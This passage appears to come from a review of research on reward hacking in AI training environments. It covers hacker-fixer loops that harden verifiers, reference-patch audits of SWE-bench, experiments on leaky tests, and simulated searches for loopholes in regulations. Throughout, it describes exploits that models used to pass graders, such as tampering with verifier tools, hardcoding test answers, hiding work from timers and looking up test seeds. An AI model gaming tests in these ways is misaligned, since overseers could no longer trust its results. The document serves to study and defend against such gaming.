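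### Grading in a separate sandbox

The published Terminal Bench exploits all tamper with the tools that the verifier uses. They work because the tests run in the same container (an isolated software environment) that the agent worked in. A fixer can add checks for each kind of tampering, but in the main run this reduced the exploits' success rate only from 50% to 39%.

Zeng and colleagues therefore move grading to a separate container before the loop begins. Their program runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the environment and uses the files that the solution changes to make a list of expected outputs. When an agent finishes a task, only the files on the list are copied to a fresh container, where the verifier runs with its own clean tools. A list that is too broad can still let files the agent has tampered with reach the verifier, while one that is too narrow leaves out part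 of an honest solution. The fixer may edit the list as well as the tests.

On Terminal Bench, the hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6 Luna, and the loop ran for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then attacked 102 tasks, with three attempts at each task under each condition. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of them. An attack counted only if it earned full reward and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed that it was an exploit.

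| Share of Opus 5's attempts that succeed | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with eight published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the published exploits. Afterwards, Opus 5 did worse with the hints than without them, probably because the hints directed it to methods that no longer worked. A developer who tested the new sandbox only against a hand-built list of known exploits would have thought it safer than it was.

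Separation made almost no difference to an attacker with the verifier's code. Such an attacker doesn't need to tamper with the grading tools if it can see which shallow checks a hollow solution has to pass. The loop helped more, but even after 15 rounds Opus 5 found at least one working exploit in 72% of the tasks. The other two attackers, Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still had success rates of 49.3% and 40.2% with the code.

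How much this matters depends on whether the agent can see the verifier. In an ordinary evaluation it cannot, so 12.1% is the relevant figure. But these benchmarks are public, and a future model might have seen their verifiers in its training data or be able to guess what they check.

Other benchmarks had the same pattern. On 155 SETA tasks, Opus 5's success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the code. On 53 KernelBench tasks, it fell from 93.1% to 0% without hints, but only from 98.1% to 81.1% with the code. Zhong and colleagues had also reached 0% on KernelBench, but had not tested a stronger attacker that could read the verifier.

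These experiments support the claim that a weaker model can harden a grader against a stronger one, but code access was essential. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from Luna, Opus 5 ended with a success rate of 91.2% instead of 63.1% when given the code itself, and 25.8% instead of 12.1% without hints. The original success rates cannot be used to estimate how weak Terminal Bench is as a whole, because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack.

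### Repeated search and a single repair

Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same 102 tasks, collecting many exploits first and then repairing the verifier once. The hacker made up to 45 attempts on each separated but unrepaired task, stopping after 15 successes, and the fixer then wrote one repair that took all the exploits into account. They tested versions with and without the checks that protect honest solutions.

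| Repair | Honest work | Attack without hints | Attack with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Loop after 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Loop after 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The full loop did better than either single repair, but it also used more computation. Its language-model calls had a recorded cost of about $153, compared with $25 for the single repair, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the cause of the difference uncertain. The result after two rounds suggests that the larger budget does not fully explain the difference. By then the hacker had made at most six attempts per task, yet the verifiers already resisted attacks better than those from the single repair with the same kind of checks.

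A task about fixing a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows what repeated rounds of attack and repair add to a single repair. After separation, the agent could still submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer stopped this, and the hacker then disabled the function that the tests used to compare results. When the fixer replaced that function, the hacker overwrote the replacement. In later exploits, the hacker made up answers for the known test cases or ended the tests early. The single repair had also replaced the submitted tests, but it still relied on the original comparison function, because no hacker had a reason to attack that function while an easier exploit was available. With the code, Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the verifier from the single repair and in none of three on the verifier from the loop.

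Extra rounds soon add little protection against attacks without hints, whose success rate fell by only one percentage point between the fifth round and the fifteenth. The success rate of attacks with the code was still falling at the end, so more rounds might have helped there. The full loop is cheap enough to use routinely, at an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, excluding some judging and preparation costs. The official Terminal Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop for auditing tasks.

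### Repairs that reject honest work

On KernelBench, the June loop's final verifier rejected every attack, but also every honest program. To save computation, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. That solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so the loop didn't detect that the fixers had blocked the function. An extra repair after the loop ended restored the honest pass rate to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus 4.7, and the attacks still failed.

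With the same extra repair, an earlier version of the verifier blocked all of Gemini's attacks without hints after five rounds, but it also rejected every honest program. Once the researchers relaxed the rules that blocked honest work, 61% of those attacks succeeded. An attack success rate is therefore informative only alongside the honest pass rate.

On Terminal Bench, a language-model solver caught many bad patches, but the pass rate for honest attempts still fell from 76.1% to 65.2% after hardening. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. This stopped programs that falsely claimed to have converged, but it also rejected solutions that used regularisation, a common and legitimate technique.

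Zeng and colleagues require each patch to pass three checks. A reviewing model looks for changes to what the task demands, the verifier must accept earlier honest solutions, and a solver that hasn't seen the verifier must complete the task from scratch. In one task, about a command-line image classifier, the patched verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the patch had omitted a file that a new solution needed from the list of outputs. The fresh solver failed, and the fixer added the file back to the list.

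Without any of these checks, Opus 5's honest pass rate fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% for the full method. Its attacks with the code also succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5% compared with 63.1%, so the checks slightly reduce security but let most honest solutions pass. The checks worked less well on SETA, where Gemini's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

We can weigh the two effects together by imagining an agent that cheats in half its attempts and works honestly in the rest. With Opus 5's success rates before hardening, 43% of the agent's full rewards would come from cheating. After the October loop, the share would be 12%. The June loop's figures for Gemini on Terminal Bench give a smaller improvement, from 34% to 20%, partly because more of the honest attempts failed.

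Even that calculation leaves out how an agent might respond. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, Codex hardcoded answers far more often when faulty tests rejected valid solutions. A patch that blocks an honest method could likewise make an agent more likely to use the remaining exploits, and in training it would teach the agent to avoid a method that works.

Some tasks have no good repair. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. The evidence that would distinguish overwriting from ordinary deletion lies outside the container, so a stricter verifier cannot help.

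### When the hacker finds nothing

Zeng and colleagues' loop labels a task "robust" if it has already accepted at least one repair, no earlier attack on the current version reached the target reward, and all three attacks in the current round fall short of it. They describe this label as a stopping outcome, not a guarantee. A few failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt fails three times in a row 51% of the time.

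Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the 310 tasks in the three benchmarks without hints. In the final tests, after hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, but it would probably find exploits in some of those with more attempts. The June result for KernelBench is stronger, because 49 failures in a row would be unlikely if the success rate were above about 6%. That bound applies only to the attackers and prompts in the experiment.

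A search can miss exploits, as it did on a KernelBench task about computing averages. GPT-5.6 Terra was both the hacker and the fixer on this benchmark. After five repairs, Terra's three attacks failed and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the work to a different processor where the timer did not measure it. Terra had missed this exploit even though it could read the verifier's code.

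A search can also find no exploits because the judge is wrong. In the October tests, Sol judged all the attacks, including its own, and an exploit that it misclassified as honest work would not have counted. The honest pass rates, in turn, may count exploits as honest passes, because Zeng and colleagues did not check whether those attempts were honest. This error is probably small. When Zhong and colleagues had a judge check their honest attempts, it flagged only five, of which people considered one a mistake and four borderline.

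### Reinforcement learning as an exploit finder

An agent in training makes many more attempts than the attackers in these experiments, and each success makes the exploit more likely next time. A search of three attempts would probably miss an exploit with a 1% chance of success, but the exploit would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 training runs. Some of the published exploits that Zhong and colleagues used as hints came from agents trained this way. In one report, agents that learned to write graphics code hid part of their work from the timer in 82 of 250 runs.

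A post on an online forum proposes using this deliberately. The developer first trains a model with a prompt that tells it to look for unintended exploits, use them, and write "CHEAT" with an explanation whenever it does. The developer then searches the responses for that word, checks which exploits are real, fixes the environment, and repeats the process until no new exploits appear. The real training run starts after that, with a normal prompt. The author suggests a bonus for real exploits and a small penalty for false reports, but warns that the method is barely tested. It worked in one environment and might not work in others.

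The labels make exploits easy to find, but they depend on the model recognising what it is doing. A model that edits its own tests has to plan the change, and can easily label it. But readers of the post pointed out that a model may learn to flatter its raters without ever reasoning about it. The developer still has to decide whether each reported exploit is real, which is much easier for a coding task than for a conversation.

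Neither version of the hacker-fixer loop has been tested against this kind of attacker yet. Zeng and colleagues suggest running their loop during training, so that the verifier improves as the agent does. They leave it to future work to test whether an agent trained on hardened verifiers cheats less.

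## Checking exploits against reference solutions in coding tasks

The hacker-fixer loops depend on a judge model to decide whether a passing attack was an exploit or honest work. Coding tasks often allow a more reliable check. Many come from real software projects where a developer has already fixed the bug, and the developer's fix, called the *reference patch*, shows at least one correct way to do the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used reference patches to check which supposed exploits and repairs were genuine.

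Rajan, the paper's only author, published it in June 2026 and had revised it twice by November, partly to correct errors that these checks exposed. Rajan read the 20 patches from the first attack that needed a closer look. After that, a model judged whatever running the code could not settle, so most of the patches judged wrong have no human label.

### Running two patches on the same inputs

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks drawn from open-source Python projects and screened by 93 professional developers. In each task, an agent reads an *issue*, which describes a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch that hidden tests grade. Rajan used 49 of the first 50 tasks, all from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django. An attacking model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and had to write up to three patches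 that would pass the tests without solving the issue.

Each patch that passed then went through a comparison with the reference:

1. A program compares the text of the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the attacker has submitted the correct fix.
2. Otherwise, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marks which of these inputs the issue describes.
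3. The script runs twice with the reference patch. Any input that gives two different results drops out, because its result depends on chance.
4. The script runs with the suspect patch. If any remaining result differs from the reference's, the patch counts as an exploit and the task as *hackable*.

One Django task concerned memoryview objects, which hold raw bytes such as binary data from a database. The reference patch copies the bytes. The table compares it with the attacker's three patches on the input from the test and two others added for illustration.

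| Patch | "memoryview" (the test's input) | "hello" | A byte that is not valid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | "memoryview" | "hello" | The same byte |
| Always returns "memoryview" | "memoryview" | "memoryview" | "memoryview" |
| Converts the bytes to text and back | "memoryview" | "hello" | Error |
| Copies the bytes with another command | "memoryview" | "hello" | The same byte |

All three patches pass the test, but only the first two are exploits. The third is a correct fix, although its text differs from the reference's. The script's labels can also be wrong. It labeled the second exploit's error as outside the issue, but Rajan read the patch and noted that the issue was specifically about binary data.

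### One rate for the tests and the attacker together

Claude Sonnet 4, the first attacker, wrote 127 patches. Of these, 25 passed, spread across 14 tasks. Five of the passing patches matched the reference patch, and two more behaved like it on every input. In three of the 14 tasks, only correct fixes had passed, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Without the comparison to reference patches, the rate would have been 28.6%, the figure Rajan published in June.

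Rajan then repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the reference excerpt and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown the excerpt | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown the excerpt | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

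The tests were the same throughout, so none of these percentages measures the tests alone. A low rate may mean that the tests are sound or that the attacker is weak. A single run also misses some of the tasks an attacker can hack. When Sonnet 5.5 saw the excerpt, it found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs, but 35 distinct tasks in total. An agent in training does not see the reference patch, so the 32.0% is closer to its situation, but such an agent also gets far more attempts.

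Sonnet 5.5's passing patches also matched the reference patch more often when the excerpt was withheld (28 of 91, or 31%) than when the model had seen it (6 of 141, or 4%). In these cases the model submitted the correct fix although it had been told to cheat, and it labelled one patch a "minimal true fix". For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is public. A search that counts every successful attack as an exploit will therefore report flaws in sound tests.

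### When a different answer is still correct

A reference patch settles less than it seems to, because it shows one correct solution and there may be others. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe the problem with three nested sets of behaviour:

what the tests check ⊆ what the task requires ⊆ what the reference does.

A wrong patch can pass if the tests don't check the requirement it fails. But the reference also includes incidental choices, such as the order of results, and a patch isn't wrong just because it differs on those. In an earlier study that compared agents' patches with reference patches, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and they couldn't tell whether most of the others were correct.

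For this reason Rajan also reports how many tasks accept a patch that differs on a case the issue describes. By that stricter count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Rajan read Sonnet 4's patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), which is between the rates from the two counts.

Yao and colleagues instead use the reference to check new tests. Their program, TestJack, has a model write tests from the task's text and keeps only those the reference passes, to guard against tests with wrong expectations. A second model then rejects any test that requires something the task did not ask for. Of 4,487 patches that had passed five coding benchmarks, TestJack rejected 34.4%, which lowered the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make a compressed file smaller and cut the end off it, which passed because the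 benchmark's test compared only the lengths.

The share of passing patches judged wrong depends heavily on how strictly reviewers treat differences from the reference solution. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing patches. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and found that 542 (40%) differed from the reference on something the instructions state. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344. The two audits covered different models and runs, so their figures are not directly comparable, but similar raw differences could produce either 43.5% or 0.9%. Rajan treats the 12 as a lower bound.

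### Repair tests that reject the correct fix

Rajan also had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits it had found. A useful repair test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the exploit, which a program can check by running the test on both. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. In a separate run, another test that failed on the reference patch asserted that a Django function decodes special characters, when it is meant to encode them. Adding such tests to the grader would have made it reject correct work.

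A judge model also read the tests and decided whether each would block its exploit. Across four versions of the procedure, it said yes 92 times. Running the tests gave these results:

| What the test did | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Accepted the reference and rejected the exploit | 31 |
| Rejected the reference | 14 |
| Accepted both the reference and the exploit | 16 |
| Gave no clear result | 31 |

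The judge was therefore wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that execution could settle. In the three versions that first discarded tests known to fail on the reference, it was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38%). A task counts as repaired only if its tests block every exploit, so a single error can change the result for the whole task. In the version without that filter, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

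These are small samples from an older model, and the pipeline had faults. A later run had overwritten the file of exploits, so in the filtered versions, 19 of the 20 exploits that Sonnet 4 was writing tests against were not the ones Rajan had verified. This raised no error, and the judge approved many of the resulting tests, so Rajan discovered the mistake only by running them.

Models can write good repair tests if the tests are filtered by running them. In later work, Rajan used newer models on 324 patches they had judged wrong, and obtained a test that met both conditions for 290.

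### What 404 hours of human repair left behind

People have repaired a similar benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, by hand. It contains 731 longer tasks in several programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) repaired 391 of them and retired 89, leaving 642. Automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the flags. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests.

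| Main defect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The team also closed several routes to cheating. When agents had internet access, one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. The new version gives agents no internet access and, like the separate sandbox of Zeng and colleagues, grades each patch in a fresh container.

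Rajan then sampled 100 of the 642 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task twice, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests also, and found exploits in 23 tasks. One exploit was a query-rewriting program that was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Rajan confirmed each exploit with a new test that the reference solution passes and the exploit fails. In another 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests but it was unclear whether the patch was correct, and Rajan did not count them.

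Rajan was looking for graders that accept wrong work, but in about 84% of the tasks the engineers repaired or retired, the main defect could make the grader reject correct work. One of the engineers' two final audits examined only failed runs, so it could not reveal a patch that had passed wrongly. The other looked for untested behaviour by reading the tests, without running any code. When the engineers found tests that missed part of a task, they almost always retired the task, because they had decided not to write new tests.

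Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36 in calls to language models, or about 29 cents a task. The engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task. These figures do not show that automation does the same job for a tiny fraction of the price:

- The $14.36 paid for attacks and comparisons on 49 tasks from a different benchmark. It covers neither the repairs nor the later attack on SWE-Bench Pro V2.
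- It leaves out computing time and the work of building the pipeline and finding its faults.
- The engineers decided what a fair task should say, and checked their decisions by having somebody solve it. Rajan's comparison takes the reference patch as given.

The two approaches complement each other. A low-effort attack can expose weak tests that careful people overlook, but it cannot show whether the instructions are fair.

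### Wrong fixes in released training data

An ordinary agent may never find an exploit that a determined attacker can. Rajan first checked the public results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified for signs that they used such exploits. After adjusting for human ratings of difficulty, the agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on the rest. Most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means. After adjusting for whether the attacker could pass a task at all, Rajan found modest evidence that weak tests also raised the pass rate (p = 0.014 with three attacks combined). The comparison could not show which of the passing solutions were wrong.

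Training data give more direct evidence. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 recorded runs that its developers had used to train a coding model by imitation, keeping each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches, all with text that differed from the reference. On a case that the issue describes, 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 patches from the R2E-Gym training set.

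A second model's verdicts matched 56 of the 60 for SWE-smith, but it marked another 32 patches as wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which model is correct where they differ. The patches came from 12 repositories that Rajan did not choose at random, and nobody labelled the patches by hand.

Some of these patches look like deliberate gaming. One identified the test's random seeds from the state of the random number generator and looked up the answers in a table. Others could be honest mistakes, such as a registry that loaded 400 of 589 components. The audit shows that weak tests let both kinds of incorrect patch into the training data for a model to imitate, but it doesn't show what the model learned from them.

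### How much leaky tests harm training

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Two groups of small language models trained on the same 250 short programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred newer tests per task. After 400 training steps, the group with the stricter tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set for a meaningful loss.

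The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled solutions from the untrained model and noted which tasks' tests accepted wrong ones. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs later failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A closer review found that about half of all such programs were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the stricter tests or their inputs. The share of wrong programs did not grow during training, even in runs of 800 steps with two other models.

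The training algorithm helps explain this. It compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. A correct program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Training pushes the model specifically towards wrong programs only when every passing attempt is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching the models to look for weak tests.

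In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They had a model write plausible wrong patches for 17,861 tasks, and in 5,351 of them (30%) a wrong patch passed the tests. For 4,889 of these tasks, they trained one agent on the original tests and another on strengthened tests, and changed nothing else. The agent trained on the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other agent reached no more than 55.5% after 350 steps. The agent trained on the original tests also appeared to master more of its training tasks (40.9% compared with 29.0%), presumably because some of its wrong patches passed.

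Several differences could explain the disagreement. All the tasks in this comparison had weak tests, while Zhang's preliminary check found leaks in only 77 of 250. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model (4 billion parameters rather than 1 to 1.5 billion) on long repairs to real code. However, most of their comparisons use one training run per condition, whereas Zhang ran five and repeated the experiment with two other models. The evidence suggests that a few leaks do little harm to small models on short tasks, but it doesn't justify the same confidence about long agent tasks.

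Neither experiment measured whether stronger tests make the trained models cheat less, which Zeng and colleagues had also left open.

### Predicting when gaming takes over

Gaming can also spread quickly during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before starting a run, when this would happen. They defined *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts game the reward. Their 325 training runs used programming problems with one of two planted loopholes. One let the model write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. The other gave full reward to any program that passed the examples in the prompt.

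A model that gamed more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected when onset occurred, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. More attempts per problem could make onset earlier, because a rare exploit then has more chances to appear in a batch, where training can reinforce it.

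Their simulator, SimHack, does not train a language model. For each problem i, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt is correct, games the reward or does neither, written Sᵢ. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary attempts B and updates the probabilities roughly as

new Sᵢ ∝ αᵢ(B) · Sᵢ + βᵢ(B).

The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on the problem. The term β adds the influence of attempts at other problems, so a trick learned on one problem can spread to others. The researchers fit both to records of real training runs, then simulate a new training plan many times to get a range of onset times.

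The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset of gaming in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%. For one plan both errors were zero, probably because gaming never reached the threshold and the researchers set onset to the final step. Without that plan, SimHack's average error would be about 12.9%.

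Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model takes about 49, so simulation uses less compute than training the larger model on each plan once a developer has about three plans to compare.

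Gaming came to dominate many of these runs but never grew in Zhang's, perhaps because the loopholes were of different types. Writing one's own test function works on every problem, so each success can reinforce the same trick for all of them. Zhang's weak tests each accepted particular wrong programs, so the models had no general trick to learn. If this explanation is right, a search should prioritize exploits that work across many tasks, even if each task also has its own flaws.

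SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems with the gaming already labelled. Deng and colleagues could label it automatically because they had planted the loopholes and had full test suites and reference solutions. For instance, they marked a model's own test function as harmful if it rejected the reference solution or accepted a program that always returned 0. Uses of a loophole that nobody had identified would not be labelled, and the simulator would count at least some of them as correct work.

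## Searching open-ended tasks that have no reference solution

Rajan could run a suspect patch alongside the developer's own fix, and Deng and colleagues had a reference solution for every problem. Many tasks for language-model agents have no reference solution. If a company asks an agent to cut its travel costs, there is no reference plan, and an unexpected plan could be a clever saving or an abuse of the airline's rules. A search can still generate such plans, but the people running it need another way to tell which ones are exploits.

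### Institutional rules as reward functions

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) treat regulations and contracts as reward functions in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. A regulation sets measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, but leaves part of its purpose unwritten. The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions. For 32 of them, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those 20 scenarios in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

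In one institution, the agent plans a trip for an air traveller. It earns 1 point for each dollar saved and 50 points for a successful arrival. One known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger buys a cheaper ticket that connects through their real destination and skips the last flight.

The agent sees the rules, the scoring rubric and any patches so far. It does not see the list of actions that the simulation recognises, or the rules for what each action leads to. Nothing in its prompt asks for loopholes. Each iteration has five steps:

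1. The agent writes six strategies in plain language.
2. A simulator, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, translates each strategy into actions from the hidden list, works out their consequences and computes a score.
3. A strategy that breaks a patch earns a reward of 0. Any other strategy earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus its rank within the group on a scale from 0 to 1.
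4. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies with above-average reward more likely.
5. Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit, and the patch joins the rules for the next iteration.

The table shows step 3 with invented scores, for four strategies instead of six and a best score so far of 100.

| Strategy | Score | Breaks a patch? | Improvement | Rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
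| A | 90 | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 120 | No | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 150 | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 400 | Yes | 0 | – | 0 |

B and C get more than the average reward of 1, so training makes them more likely. D has by far the highest score but gets no reward, so the agent gets the most reward by finding ways to raise its score that no patch forbids yet.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the agent, Qwen3-30B, for ten iterations, for a total of 60 strategies per institution. The model often refused when they asked it outright to hack the system, but almost never when they asked it to maximise the score.

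### Later amendments as the independent check

The amendments that the researchers removed are the independent check. A judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, decides whether a strategy exploits the same loophole that an amendment closed. *Recall* is the share of amendments that at least one strategy matches, and *precision* is the share of strategies that match an amendment. For the planted loopholes, the researchers wrote the equivalent patches in advance. The other three methods in the table do not train the model and were allowed the same number of strategies.

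| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 60 strategies at once | 53.8% | 84.3% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Prompting again after each patch | 42.8% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, but the untrained model had already matched more than half of the amendments. Training gave no clear advantage on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each of those institutions having only one loophole, so a method has little left to gain after finding it. An agent trained on the real rules scored more than 15 points higher on both planted sets than agents trained directly on those sets, though this figure is for its best checkpoint.

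The model had probably read about many of the real loopholes. It used the term "hidden-city ticketing" in one of its airline strategies. In the drug patent run, the patches followed the order of the real 2003 and 2013 reforms, then moved on to reforms that Congress has only debated. A model that knows this history could reproduce it without discovering anything. But memory cannot fully explain the results, because the agents also found about half of the loopholes in the invented worlds.

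The judge may also accept matches too easily. One airline strategy matched nine of the ten amendments, and the first strategy found in each institution matched 44% on average. Liu and colleagues count the airline strategy's advice to compare fuel surcharges as exploiting a gap in auditing, although a careful shopper would do the same.

People checked the judge and the simulator's translation of strategies into actions. Two annotators labelled 100 pairs of strategies and amendments and agreed on 83. A third person settled the other 17, and the judge's answers matched the final human labels on 93 of the 100 pairs. In another sample, annotators accepted the simulator's translations in 90% of their labels. They did not see the resulting scores, so this check did not test whether a strategy would have had the simulated consequences in reality.

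The agent could also have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, the researchers asked the policy model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right only 53.7% of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but training can instil habits that raise a score even if the model cannot predict that score when asked.

The amendments cover only loopholes that regulators noticed. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the strategies for the real rules matched no amendment, and they report this share as a measure of novelty. But such strategies count as errors in the precision figure. Without a reference, an unnoticed loophole looks the same as a false alarm, so the researchers recommend that a domain expert verify any loophole before anyone acts on it.

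### Does patching settle down?

Liu and colleagues claim that finding and patching loopholes does not converge, because each patch directs the search towards subtler exploits. To test this, they extended training to 100 iterations in five of the institutions.

| Institution | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration | Amendments matched |
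|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The number of loopholes kept growing, but it is a running total, so it could never fall. The other columns show a different pattern. In two of the five institutions, the best score came at the start, and by the last iteration no strategy passed in four of the five. The patches may have closed every route the agent knew, which is close to what most people would call settling down.

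It could also mean that the patches had made it impossible to profit while following the rules. The hacker-fixer loops test each repair with an honest solver, but SocioHack has no such step. A patch that banned all connecting flights would stop hidden-city ticketing and many ordinary trips, and SocioHack's loop would not detect the damage.

The pass rates are also rough. If each iteration still had six strategies, a 17% pass rate means that one strategy passed. If a fifth of an agent's strategies passed on average, all six would still fail 26% of the time. A longer search did not always match more amendments. The 65 airline loopholes from the long run matched seven of the ten amendments, fewer than the one strategy from the main experiment matched.

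The researchers' better evidence comes from reading the outputs. In the drug-patent and credit-card institutions, later strategies used the language of the patches but kept the same underlying exploit, because many patches had addressed the wording of a reward and not the mechanism. This shows that bad patches fail, but leaves open whether good ones would eventually suffice. Testing that would require attacking the final rules with a fresh agent and checking that honest strategies still earn points under them.

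Multiplying the rubric's penalties by as much as 20 did not solve the problem either. It delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on recall, because a penalty deters only behaviour that the rubric already lists.

### Regret in open-ended tasks

SocioHack searches for strategies within institutions that people or a language model have written in advance. A regret-based generator would instead choose the institutions. Such generators, including SPADE, exist for language-model agents, but they rely on the reward as written, as regret search in mazes does.

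Under the airline rubric, a traveller has no regret after buying a hidden-city ticket that is the cheapest option, but has some after settling for a smaller, honest discount. As with the lava map, the generator would favour producing such a route only until the agent had learned the exploit.

It might be better to search for situations where several plausible readings of a rule's purpose conflict, as He and Dragan did with rewards built from six driving features. But nobody has such a short list of features for the purpose of a bankruptcy law, and someone would still have to decide which reading was right.

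### A grader that failed during training

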